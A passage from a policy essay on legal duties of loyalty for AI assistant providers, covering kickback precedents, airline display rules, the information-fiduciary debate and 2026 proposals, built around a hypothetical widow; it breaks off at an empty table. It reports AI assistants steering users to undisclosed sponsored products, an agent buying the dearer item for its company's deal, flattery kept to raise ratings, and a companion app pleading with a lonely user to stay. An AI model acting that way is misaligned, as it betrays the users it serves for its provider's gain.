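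Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used the software for five years, told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't recall seeing such an alert (*In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, 2020). Even a doctor looking at the screen had no way to tell who had paid for a prompt.

Prosecutors relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to knowingly take payment for recommending something that a federal health program pays for. They did not have to prove that any patient was harmed. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlement also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and about false claims of what the software could do. The company may still run sponsored alerts, but only after an independent body approves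 each one.

### Neutral ranking of flights

Airline reservation systems once posed a similar problem. In the early 1980s, American travel agents found and booked flights on computer systems controlled by airlines, which put their own flights near the top of the screen. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the practice. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a system could not rank flights by anything directly or indirectly related to which airline operated them. It could use criteria such as journey time if it applied them consistently to every airline and route.

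The rule applied to the order of the list, which rival airlines could inspect and had good reason to. It did not forbid payments or require anyone to prove that a passenger had lost money. The Department of Justice later found that the rules against bias seemed to have achieved their aims without significant enforcement problems or harmful side effects.

A reservation system could still favour its owners through criteria that looked neutral. In the 1990s the Apollo system, which United and other airlines owned, listed an Alaska Airlines one-stop flight from Orange County to Seattle below connecting flights that took much longer. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year. In response, the regulator required systems either to give significant weight to total journey time or to rank single-plane flights above connections. It added in the Federal Register (1997) that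 it could pursue other ranking abuses under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices.

The government let the rules lapse in 2004. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) explains that the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, which removed the main reason for regulating the systems. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, so they depended less on the systems. The department kept the ban on biased displays for only six more months.

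The department did this even though it expected some bias to return, since the companies running the systems wanted to sell better positions and airlines would pay only if those positions brought in bookings. It also rejected a comparison with supermarkets that sell shelf space, because a shopper can see the whole shelf while the traveller never sees the agent's screen. A passenger who got a poor flight would probably assume that the better one was full, and so would not know to change agents. Still, the department decided that travellers and agents would soon have enough other sources of information to make serious bias unprofitable.

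The Department of Transportation later warned online agents and reservation systems to treat airlines equitably in their displays, and in 2016 it issued a new rule, *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The rule, still in force in July 2026, allows a flight-search tool to favour certain airlines if it discloses this at the top of every page of results, but the flights that best fit the user's request must still rank first.

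This rule may already apply to some AI assistants. It covers ticket agents whose systems combine flights from several airlines and show them to American consumers on a computer or phone. Wu and colleagues tested assistants that often recommended more expensive sponsored flights without disclosing the sponsorship. An American travel company whose assistant did the same could be breaking the rule. The company would have a better defence if the assistant replied aloud, since the rule concerns displays.

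### Which tools would work on an assistant

These rules rely on different tools, and each of them would stop some ways of profiting from the widow and leave others open.

| Tool | Earlier use | What it could do about an assistant | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the payment | Investment commissions, medical kickbacks | Remove the $5 that makes the $108 item worth recommending | The provider's own goods, its use of her data, her subscription |
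| Presume abuse | Gifts to carers | Make the provider justify a large purchase or gift | Small purchases that nobody would challenge |
| Separate the money | Nursing homes | Protect any balance that the provider holds for her | Money that she has allowed it to spend |
| Demand accounts | Representative payees | Give a relative or reviewer a record of each purchase | Better offers that the assistant passed over |
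| Require neutral ranking | Airline reservation systems | Cover the provider's own goods as well as sponsored ones | Choices with no agreed measure of quality |

The evidence is strongest for banning the payment, but it comes from human sellers who kept the commission. A broker who earns more from an expensive annuity has a personal reason to recommend it. The language models in the flight experiments earned nothing and responded mainly to their instructions. A ban would therefore have to influence the people who write those instructions and design the ranking. It would also have to cover more than commissions. British product companies found other ways to pay advisers within a year, and a shop could pay an AI provider in data, computing services or a share of future sales.

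The provider would then have to raise the widow's monthly fee from $8 to $19.25 to replace the $135 a year that sellers pay it. She would still be $81 a year better off, because she would no longer overpay by $216. But she might cancel, because she would see the higher fee every month and had never noticed the overpayment. The British experience suggests that poorer customers would be the first to go without an assistant. A blind or housebound person may then struggle to get groceries, whereas an investor without an adviser can still leave savings in the bank.

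The mortgage rule offers a way around this. If every seller paid the same $1.50 on each of her 90 purchases, the provider would still make $135 and would have no reason to prefer one seller to another. It would still have a reason to encourage more purchases, just as a mortgage broker gains from a larger loan. Sellers would gain nothing by paying more, so they would probably accept this system only if the law required it.

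Presuming abuse might work better against a provider than against a carer, because a provider can keep records of which offers the assistant considered and why it chose one. A carer who has to prove that she put no pressure on an old woman may have only her own word. But California's rule suits a single large gift that relatives notice after a death better than it suits small purchases, because no relative will sue over an $8 difference on washing powder. A regulator could apply a presumption to all of a provider's sponsored purchases at once, though that would be a new kind of rule. California courts also wait until after the event to decide who was dependent, so a provider that wanted to know in advance would have to watch its users for signs of dementia or treat everyone as though the presumption applied to them.

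The payee system suggests that accurate spending records can fail to reveal a conflict of interest. An assistant could list the widow's purchases correctly to the cent, and the list would look much like that of a well-served customer. To tell whether the assistant had steered her, a reviewer would need to know what else was for sale that day.

Neutral ranking fits the widow's problem best, because it applies to the choice itself and doesn't depend on her noticing anything. The government dropped the airline rules because it expected travellers and their agents to check other sources, which she can't do. But flights can be ranked by price and arrival time, which everyone measures in the same way. A rule could require an assistant to put the cheapest equivalent washing powder first. Such a rule would be much harder to write for dentists or home helps, and the opioid menu shows that giving every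 option equal prominence can itself be biased.

Another advantage of the older rules was that regulators usually knew whom to inspect. Nursing homes, financial advisers and mortgage brokers need a licence or certificate, and can lose it. A company needs no such approval to offer an AI assistant that shops, pays bills and provides companionship.

Earlier rules also do little to address a helper who profits simply by making himself needed. California's rule on carers who marry the people they look after comes closest, but it protects the person's estate rather than their independence. A ban on commissions would not affect a companion app that pleads with a lonely man to stay, because he is the one paying for it.

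## What is an information fiduciary, and what became of the idea?

Carers, nursing homes and mortgage brokers each have rules specific to their work, but some American legal scholars have proposed a more general rule for companies that collect personal information. An information fiduciary, as they define it, is a company that owes its users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality because of what it learns about them. They mostly had search engines and social networks in mind. Politicians of both parties took an interest, but Congress never enacted the idea. It is still the most developed attempt to apply fiduciary law to technology companies, and its critics found weaknesses that any similar duty for an assistant's provider would have to avoid.

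### Balkin's argument

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, suggested in his book *The Digital Person* (2004) that companies holding people's data should have a fiduciary relationship with them. Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, developed the idea into a theory in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), where he asked what follows if a fiduciary looks after information instead of property. He pointed out that lawyers, doctors and accountants are already in this position. They may not use a client's secrets against the client, and a client can sue them if they do.

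Balkin gave the full argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), which the UC Davis Law Review published the following year. It runs roughly like this:

1. People need online services, and to use them they must hand over personal information.
2. They can't monitor what happens to it. Companies keep their operations secret, and users do not understand how a company will use the information later.
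3. The companies encourage people to trust them.
4. Patients and clients depend on doctors and lawyers in the same way, and the law responds by making doctors and lawyers fiduciaries.
5. The law should therefore treat many online companies as fiduciaries too, with duties suited to the service.

The idea depends mostly on a comparison with doctors and lawyers, which Balkin bases on the trust that a service invites and the dependence that it creates. A small firm could therefore be an information fiduciary, and size alone does not make a company one. The company must also have a relationship with the person whose data it uses. A lender that buys a stranger's data and uses it to refuse her a loan has no such relationship, because she never trusted the lender with anything. *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (Balkin, 2018) proposes a separate theory for such cases, modelled on the law of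 pollution.

The 2018 article also applies the theory to Amazon's Alexa. Someone who talks to the device in her kitchen is talking to Amazon, which stores what she says on its own computers. Balkin compares Alexa to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who sees every foolish thing his employer does and is expected to keep quiet about it.

### Duties weaker than a doctor's

In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin writes that a company's duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty must "run with the data". If the hypothetical widow's assistant sent her prescriptions to a delivery firm, that firm would have to accept the same duties.

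Balkin gives three reasons why these duties are lighter for a company than for a doctor. First, many online companies fund their services by making money from personal data, which doctors and lawyers do not do. Second, social networks and search engines want people to express themselves in public as much as possible, even if those people later regret it. Third, patients expect a doctor to warn them of dangers to their health, but people don't expect that much care from a search engine. He concludes that a company's central obligation is to avoid behaving like a con artist, who wins people's trust to get their information and then works against them.

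This standard is clearest in extreme cases. A company behaves like a con artist if it asks the widow about her habits "to find you the best deals" and then uses her answers to sell her the $108 item, but not if it shows a labelled advertisement beside its search results. An assistant that generally gives good advice but takes a seller's $5 whenever two products are similar falls between the two, and Balkin's standard does not clearly settle its case.

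### The constitutional argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and companies have used it to challenge privacy laws by arguing that data is speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Balkin answers that a doctor generally has no constitutional right to reveal a patient's secrets, even if a stranger who learned them might have one. Information shared between a fiduciary and a client is not part of public debate, so the government can regulate it more freely. By the same reasoning, he argues that the police should need a warrant to get a user's data from an information fiduciary.

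David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, called this "a First Amendment fantasy" in a 2020 interview with Fitch. He cited *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. He also doubted that precedents about the close personal relationship between a professional and a client could apply to a company with billions of users. The Court did allow rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, so courts could still accept Balkin's argument, but nobody drafting a law could rely on that.

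Rules against steering depend less on Balkin's theory than privacy rules do. Balkin notes that consumer protection law may regulate market behaviour that happens to involve speech. The government therefore probably doesn't need his theory to forbid a hidden commission, though it might need the theory to control what a company does with lawfully collected data.

By 2020 Balkin had proposed another way to impose fiduciary duties. American law generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* treats this shield as a subsidy that the government can attach conditions to. To keep it, companies would have to accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to their services, and let regulators inspect their algorithms. The government would have less leverage over a company whose own software writes the text, because the shield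 covers what other people write.

### The grand bargain

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a way to get companies to agree. In *How to Exercise the Power You Didn’t Ask For*, he observes that nobody expects diners to research food safety before eating out, or to opt out of restaurants that might poison them. Good practice with personal data is harder to define than food safety, since many customers value personalization. He therefore looks to professionals such as financial planners, who use what they know about a client to help that client.

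Zittrain had earlier suggested rewarding companies that volunteered to become information fiduciaries, for example with tax incentives or legal immunities. Balkin and Zittrain (2016) developed this idea in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*. They worried about advice as well as privacy, because people with money could quietly influence what a company tells its users. Under their plan, a company would promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly or abuse its users' trust. In return, a federal statute would override many state and local privacy laws.

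Pozen told Fitch that this was "a raw deal for the public". California had since passed a broad privacy law, and state attorneys general had long enforced rules against unfair and deceptive practices. The companies would be exempt from some of these laws in exchange for promising not to act like con artists, which is mostly illegal already.

### Can a company serve both its users and its shareholders?

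*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known critique of the theory, and its main example is Facebook. Lina Khan later chaired the FTC.

Khan and Pozen argued that, without a change in corporate law, Facebook's directors would have to put their duty to shareholders ahead of a fiduciary duty to users. Facebook is incorporated in Delaware, where directors must serve the interests of shareholders. Compulsive use, divisive posts and weak privacy are often good for its profits, so a director who made the site less addictive would help users at shareholders' expense.

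*The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* replies that the theory is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. Tuch (2021) explains why in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Corporate law places duties on directors, while Balkin's proposal would place them on the company. Directors must keep the company within the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a director who deliberately had Facebook ignore a statutory duty to its users would breach his duty to Facebook. Courts also almost never punish directors for making too little money. Outside company takeovers, the only known American example is a 1919 case against the Ford Motor Company, whose founder had openly admitted that profit was incidental.

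Banks already work under both sets of duties. Goldman Sachs, another Delaware company, manages more than $1 trillion for customers and owes them fiduciary duties. When the toy retailer eToys sued Goldman over the retailer's stock market launch, Goldman did not argue in its briefs that its directors' duties to shareholders excused it, according to Tuch.

The objection therefore fails as a point of law, but it still has some force as a prediction about behaviour. Tuch accepts that directors who own shares may be tempted to break the rules, and suggests raising the penalties or the chance of detection. Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) consider the objection only partly addressed. The penalty might have to be very large. In the widow's case, steering 100,000 customers like her earns the provider $13.5 million a year. If the provider had a 10% chance of being caught in any year, a penalty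 below $135 million would leave steering profitable on average.

### Can a business built on advertising be loyal?

Khan and Pozen summarized their argument in *Symposium*. They wrote that Facebook would have little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers paid it. Balkin had ruled out abolishing Facebook's kind of advertising, so Khan and Pozen did not see how a duty of loyalty could work.

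Balkin agrees about the incentive. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), he explains that companies compete for attention and so gain from showing people whatever arouses strong emotions, even if it is false. Earlier he stressed how limited the fiduciary duties he proposed would be, because companies use personal data to pay for their services, but by 2020 he expected the duties to transform existing business models.

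Those are different proposals, and the objection succeeds against only one. A duty that leaves the business alone and forbids only outright betrayal would do little. A stricter duty could do much more, but companies would have to give up some of their income. Tuch accepts this but doesn't see it as a reason to reject the duty, since the law often imposes fiduciary duties on people precisely because they could gain from disloyalty. He adds that critics who want tougher regulation might even prefer the stricter version. That seems right, but its supporters could no longer claim that the theory avoids heavy-handed intervention, which is what made it attractive to politicians and companies.

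### Is a social network anything like a doctor?

Khan and Pozen found several differences between doctors and Facebook. A doctor applies expert judgement to one patient, while Facebook gives everyone access to a communications network. A doctor can't treat someone without knowing her symptoms, but Facebook could carry her messages without tracking her across the internet. Patients also understand roughly what doctors do and how they earn a living, whereas surveys suggested that more than two thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

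Balkin had conceded from the start that Facebook need not have a psychotherapist's duties, but he claims that both know far more about their clients than their clients know about them. Pozen replied, in the interview with Fitch, that online companies create much of that imbalance themselves, and that the law should attack it directly instead of making it a little safer. Solove wrote on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that Khan and Pozen had taken the idea "far too literally". Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020) suggests that online companies resemble trustees more than professionals in many respects.

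The objection is persuasive against a social network, but its strength depends on the product. An assistant that chooses washing powder for one woman is giving her individual advice, and to do that it needs to know her address, her budget and perhaps her allergies. Whichever product she uses, it remains a problem that she doesn't know how the provider earns its money.

### Would the label crowd out stronger rules?

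Finally, Khan and Pozen feared that a fiduciary law would "cannibalize rather than complement" other reforms, a phrase Tuch quotes. Congress might lose interest in breaking up Facebook if it had declared the company a loyal guardian of people's data. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken favourably of the idea, and Pozen told Fitch that this should worry anyone who wanted to keep a breakup possible. Pozen would rather treat large platforms as public infrastructure, limit the lines of business they may enter, and treat the data they hoard as a kind of pollution that the government could tax.

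*The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* responds that fiduciary duties are no substitute for competition law, and that competition law alone might even make some threats to privacy worse. The 2016 bargain gives the critics some support, since it would have replaced state laws with a weaker promise. The 2020 version is much harder to call lenient, because it would require interoperability and inspection. Congress has enacted neither, so nobody has been able to test whether one reform would crowd out the others.

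### Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, American privacy scholars, kept the idea of loyalty but relied less on the comparison with doctors. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they propose that a company should act in the best interests of people who expose their data to it, to the extent of that exposure. The company could not design products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) describes the proposal as a "no conflict" rule.

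The difference matters in cases that Balkin's standard leaves unclear. Suppose the widow's assistant ranks products partly by what sellers pay. Balkin would ask whether the provider had betrayed the trust that people reasonably place in that kind of service. Under Richards and Hartzog's rule, the ranking might be disloyal because its design sets the provider's interest against hers, much as a trustee's secret commission is wrong even if the house was worth the price. Because their rule limits the duty to the extent of a person's exposure, the duty also grows as she relies on the service more. A company that knows someone's bank balance, medicines and worries would owe her more than one that knows only her postcode.

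"Best interests" is a vague standard for a business to follow, so Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, proposed adding specific rules on five subjects: collecting data, personalizing services, giving others access to data, influencing people's choices, and managing how users deal with one another. Of these, influencing people's choices is the closest to steering. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2024), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, acknowledged that people were still unsure exactly what the duty should require.

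### What legislators did

Harold Feld, writing for the LPE Project in 2019, noted that no court had yet found a company to be an information fiduciary under existing law. He thought the theory was more useful as a model for legislation, and several legislatures tried to use it that way.

| Law or bill | What it required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act, US Senate, 2018 | Duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality for online services | Did not pass; reintroduced in 2021 and 2023 |
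| New York Privacy Act, S5642, 2019 | Act in the consumer's best interests, without regard to the company's own | Did not pass |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Under the heading "duty of loyalty", limits on collecting and using data | Approved by a House committee, 53 to 2, but never reached the full House |
| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Consent, security and other data protection rules for "data fiduciaries" | Enacted |

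More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which Khan and Pozen described as effectively Balkin's proposal. Its duty of loyalty barred a company from using data that identified a person if the use met two conditions. The use had to benefit the company to the user's detriment, and it had to either cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

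The widow's provider gains $135 at her expense, which satisfies the first part. Her $216 loss might not be material, and a court might not find a commission on washing powder highly offensive. A more basic limit is that the bill, like much of the theory, regulates only the use of personal data. If the assistant moves sponsored products to the top for every customer, the provider can overcharge the widow without knowing anything about her.

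New York's bill went further. It addressed the shareholder objection by making the duty to consumers override any duty to a company's owners, and it let consumers sue. Many American states have since passed more ordinary privacy laws. *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries* describes most of them as friendly to business, with exceptions for targeted advertising and no right for individuals to sue.

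India adopted the name but imposed much weaker duties. In 2018 an official committee led by a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, recommended the term "data fiduciary" because people who hand over data expect fair treatment. The 2023 Act applies the term to anyone who decides why and how to process personal data, whom European law calls a "controller". A data fiduciary must have consent or another permitted reason for using data, keep the data secure and report breaches. It faces penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The Act contains no general duty to put the person's interests first or to avoid conflicts. An Indian provider could therefore take sellers' money for recommendations and still comply with the Act, which supports Khan and Pozen's fear that legislators would weaken the concept.

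### Users who are impaired or isolated

Balkin and his critics argue mainly about an ordinary adult dealing with a company that knows too much about them. The widow fits Balkin's premises better because she needs the service more, is less able to monitor it, and may trust it completely.

But a person with dementia doesn't necessarily get stronger protection. Balkin ties a company's duties partly to how much trust its users can reasonably have, and the Data Care Act refers to a reasonable user. She may trust an assistant more than a reasonable person would. Balkin's remark that people don't expect a search engine to look after them doesn't describe her well either. If she pays the same bill twice, the assistant may be the only one able to notice, but a duty not to betray her would not require it to tell her.

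Balkin's first essay contains a more helpful idea, that duties should reflect the kinds of dependence a service produces and encourages. On that principle, a company whose app presents itself as a lonely man's friend would owe him more than a company that provides him with maps, without anyone having to diagnose him first. However, because the principle bases duties on the product rather than the person, it would be harder to apply to a general assistant that most people use for recipes and he uses for company.

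The theory protects impaired users best against a provider that exploits information about them. A provider that used signs of memory loss to choose who sees the $108 item would breach every version of the duty. But confidentiality could harm the widow, because the provider might not be free to warn her daughter about strange purchases unless the widow had agreed to it while she was well.

Haupt's comparison with trustees fits a dependent person better than the comparison with doctors, because a patient can usually ask questions and find another doctor. Trusts have long served children and adults who can't manage their own property, and the law doesn't require those beneficiaries to supervise the trustee. In *Keech v Sandford*, for example, the child did not have to notice that his trustee had taken the lease.

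Some American courts also consider impairment when they decide whether a fiduciary relationship exists. Illinois judges look at differences in age, health, mental condition and business experience, and at how far one person entrusted her affairs to the other. Each of these factors would weigh strongly in the widow's favor. But courts decide such cases one at a time, after somebody sues, and they developed this test for relatives and advisers, so they would have to extend it to a software company.

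Under India's Act, if a disabled adult has a lawful guardian, a company must get the guardian's consent before processing the adult's data. The Act's ban on tracking and targeted advertising covers only children. A woman with early dementia and no guardian counts as an ordinary adult, so a company may track her and advertise to her once she has agreed.

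## Should an assistant's provider owe its users a duty of loyalty?

Fiduciary law fits an assistant that orders a person's groceries better than it fits a social network, because the assistant acts for that person and a social network seldom acts for anyone in particular. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed its instructions, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty. It is unsettled whether the company behind the software owes that duty. Some scholars think courts could impose it today, others want a statute, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would create such a duty.

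### How someone becomes a fiduciary

A trustee becomes a fiduciary by accepting the position, regardless of how much the beneficiary trusts her. Outside recognised categories such as trusteeship, courts look at the facts of the relationship. The philosopher Benjamin Lange sets out the usual test in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. A person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, expressly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest, if that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. Power over someone is not enough. An employer's decisions can transform an employee's life, but an employer does not undertake to put employees' interests first.

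AI companies are not a recognised category of fiduciary, so whether they owe fiduciary duties depends on whether they give an undertaking of this kind. Lange argues that they can give it through design instead of a contract. An assistant built for advice or companionship acts as if it is attentive to the user and cares about their interests, which invites reliance. In the April 2026 article *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes that courts examine how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how far users actually rely on it. Marks adds that the assistant's own words can create the duty. Suppose a companion app's advertisements promise nothing, but its chatbot tells a lonely man every evening that it is looking out for him. The company could owe him fiduciary duties because of what the chatbot said, even though no employee wrote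 it.

A caring manner alone is weak evidence of a duty of loyalty, since a good car salesman is attentive too and the law does not make him the customer's fiduciary. It matters more that the assistant in the hypothetical widow's case chooses her household goods and buys them with her money, because people who do that for someone else normally claim to be working for that person. Lange would also ask how much personal information the assistant invites users to share and how long the company expects them to keep using it. By those measures, a general-purpose assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and given it standing instructions and personal history.

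The requirement that reliance be reasonable could exclude some of the people who most need the duty. Marks describes cases ranging from systems that companies market as therapists or advisers to systems that users treat as authorities although they were never presented as such. For example, a woman with dementia may ask a recipe app what to do about her pension. The app's maker could fairly reply that it never invited that kind of trust, but the reply would be weaker if the app had answered her pension questions for six months.

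### Can the terms of service cancel the duty?

Consumer terms for the leading AI models usually put the risk on the user, according to Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for evaluating AI agents against legal standards. The terms warn users not to treat answers as professional advice, supply the service "as is" and cap the company's liability. In some business terms, the company expressly denies acting as the customer's agent. Legal-technology companies, by contrast, often accept a limited agency role and a duty of confidentiality so that lawyers can use their software for confidential work. Companies can evidently accept a limited duty when a customer insists on it, but the widow lacks the bargaining power to do so.

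Whether a disclaimer would work depends partly on what fiduciary duties are. In Lange's view, they rest on the undertaking, which the law typically enforces even when the contract disavows it. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel instead regarded fiduciary duties as default contract terms, the ones the two sides would have chosen if they had bargained over them. On that view, the two sides can also agree to different terms, and the law sometimes lets them. Delaware, for example, allows a limited liability company's governing agreement to remove its managers' fiduciary duties.

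Business partners may negotiate such an agreement with lawyers, whereas the widow just tapped "accept". Marks argues that a company should not be able to encourage people to trust it as a fiduciary and then disclaim a fiduciary's responsibility in boilerplate. That is a good argument about what the rule should be, but American courts often enforce online terms that users have not read, so a provider's lawyers could reasonably think a disclaimer worth including.

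### Who would owe the duty, and how would the law impose it?

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea of loyalty to assistants such as Siri and Alexa in *AI loyalty* (2020), when such assistants could do little. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and put the user's interests first. To make a system more loyal, a designer would remove payments that influence recommendations, clearly tell the user about any that remain, and let users or auditors see the system's goals.

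They considered several ways to bring this about and doubted that the mildest would work, since critics often accuse self-regulating industries of doing little of substance and customers often prefer speed or a low price to transparency. They also saw that a legislature would struggle to define a user's "best interest". Their most useful suggestion is to separate disloyalty, such as a worse choice that earns the company a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are unclear. A court could then rule on the washing powder case without having to decide what makes the widow's life go well.

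Marks places the duty on the deployer, because the deployer made the assistant available to the user. The duty of loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. The deployer would also owe confidentiality, and competence suited to the system's intended purpose and actual capabilities. These duties would extend only as far as the system's role, so a company whose chatbot gives health tips would not take on a doctor's duties to the user.

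A narrower proposal comes from Genasci Smith and colleagues. They would bind both the developer and the deployer, but only when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and only within that task. Their model is the American law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would start with sectors such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. The developer and deployer would have four obligations:

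1. Disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Keep the agent from steering users toward the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
3. Use the data from a task only to carry out that task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

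| Proposal | Who owes the duty | When it applies | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Makers of AI systems | When a consumer system recommends something or acts for the user | Anything from market pressure to legislation |
| Marks | The deployer | When the system has cultivated a user's trust | Courts, using existing law |
| Lange | Whoever controls training, monitoring or updates | When someone uses a commercial assistant over a long period | A moral argument about how companies should organise themselves |
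| Genasci Smith and colleagues | The developer and the deployer | When an agent carries out a delegated task, at first in health and finance | A new statute |

Marks thinks that courts can begin recognising a duty of loyalty now, while Genasci Smith and colleagues think that legislation or regulation is necessary. They disagree partly about which body of law to use. Genasci Smith and colleagues start from agency law, in which the person who delegates must control the agent directly. The widow does not control the company that runs her assistant, so the company is not her agent. The law also treats software as a tool of the person using it, so the assistant can't be her agent either. Marks relies on the broader inquiry courts have long used to recognise fiduciary relationships in new settings, which does not depend on the same kind of control.

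Marks may well be right that a judge could find a fiduciary relationship in a suitable case. But a ruling about a therapy chatbot in one state would give the maker of a grocery assistant in another state very little guidance. It would also come only after someone had discovered the steering, found a lawyer and got past the terms of service. Dependent users are unlikely to bring the early cases that this approach needs.

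### Lange's four duties

Lange gives the fullest account of what the duties would require inside a company. On this account, a company either is a fiduciary or is not, but the duties demand more as users rely more on the product, so the maker of a companion app must take more care and disclose more than the maker of a productivity tool. Whoever sets a model's training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever controls monitoring and updates owes care and good faith. If a shop builds its assistant on another company's model, both businesses may have duties.

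The main problem under a duty of loyalty is what a company measures when it decides how to improve its assistant. Suppose the provider tracks whether users' bills get paid on time, how highly users rate the answers, and how many users renew their subscriptions. Getting more bills paid on time serves users and creates no conflict. Ratings are a flawed guide to a person's interests, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence rather than loyalty. It becomes disloyal if the provider learns that flattery is raising the ratings and keeps it because removing it would reduce use. Renewals bring in money directly, so a provider that shapes the assistant's behaviour to raise them has a conflict from the start, and that conflict breaches the duty even if no user is harmed.

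The duty of care includes an obligation to look for harm. Harm may build up over months of conversations that each look innocent, and the provider can see the pattern in its records while the user can't. A provider that could look for such a pattern and doesn't has breached the duty, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. In the widow's case, the provider would have to check whether users who keep repeating questions also buy more sponsored goods. Lange admits that this obligation gives a company a reason to watch people more closely. A company may choose a design that keeps conversations private, even though it will then know less, as long as its purpose isn't to avoid finding out about harm.

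The duty of candour continues after sign-up, so the provider must also disclose important changes as they occur. Lange cites the companion app Replika, whose maker changed how the companions behaved without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the users' online community then rose about fivefold. Disclosure at sign-up is also a poor remedy for a lasting tendency such as flattery, because people forget the warning or assume it doesn't apply to the present conversation, so the assistant has to be candid at the time. By the same reasoning, the widow's assistant would have to mention the seller's $5 whenever it proposes the $108 item. Even that might not help if she can't keep the fact in mind while she decides.

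Good faith limits the reasons for which a provider may change the assistant. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant argue with users more because the developer believes this is good for them. It announces the change in advance and expects to lose business. The developer has still breached the duty, because users signed up for an assistant and did not authorise the company to improve them. A provider may make changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse.

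Good faith would protect a blind man who has set up his assistant exactly as he wants it, but it might also delay a provider's spending checks for users who seem confused. Lange would ask the provider to document its reasons for the checks and, where possible, offer them as a setting. The theory also assumes that people use the assistant voluntarily, and Lange leaves open the question of "dependency settings". It therefore needs more work before anyone applies it to a woman who can no longer manage without her assistant.

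### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, as its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it later that month. On 23 July, Senators Kelly and Justice introduced a separate bill, the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, which went to the same committee.

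Much of Warner's bill is about competition. It would let people choose an AI agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform could not unreasonably block the agent, and the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC. One aim, according to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), is to let users change agents freely. That would help someone like the blind man who stays with a bad assistant because switching is too hard, though he would still have to set up the new one.

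Warner's July announcement described the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. The June draft lists more specific duties. An agent may not manage a user's purchases or accounts in ways that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. It may not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or any other secondary commercial purpose. Neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" can waive these duties. This makes them stricter than a trustee's duties, because a beneficiary may consent to a trustee's conflict.

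The wording about benefit has an odd gap, because the $5 commission goes to the company that provides the software, not to the software itself. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, and the ban on foreseeable harm would cover the widow's $8 in any case. But a provider that took a secret commission without raising the price could argue that it had neither gained at the user's expense nor harmed her, an argument that would fail if a trustee made it.

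The draft would also let independent bodies certify providers, and the law would presume that a certified provider complies unless someone shows otherwise. No single provider or platform may own or control such a body or supply most of its income. But three providers could each supply a third of that income, so a body could still depend entirely on the industry it certifies.

### The widow under each rule

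The proposals give different answers once the details of the widow's case change.

| What the provider does | Marks | Lange | Genasci Smith and colleagues | June draft of the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
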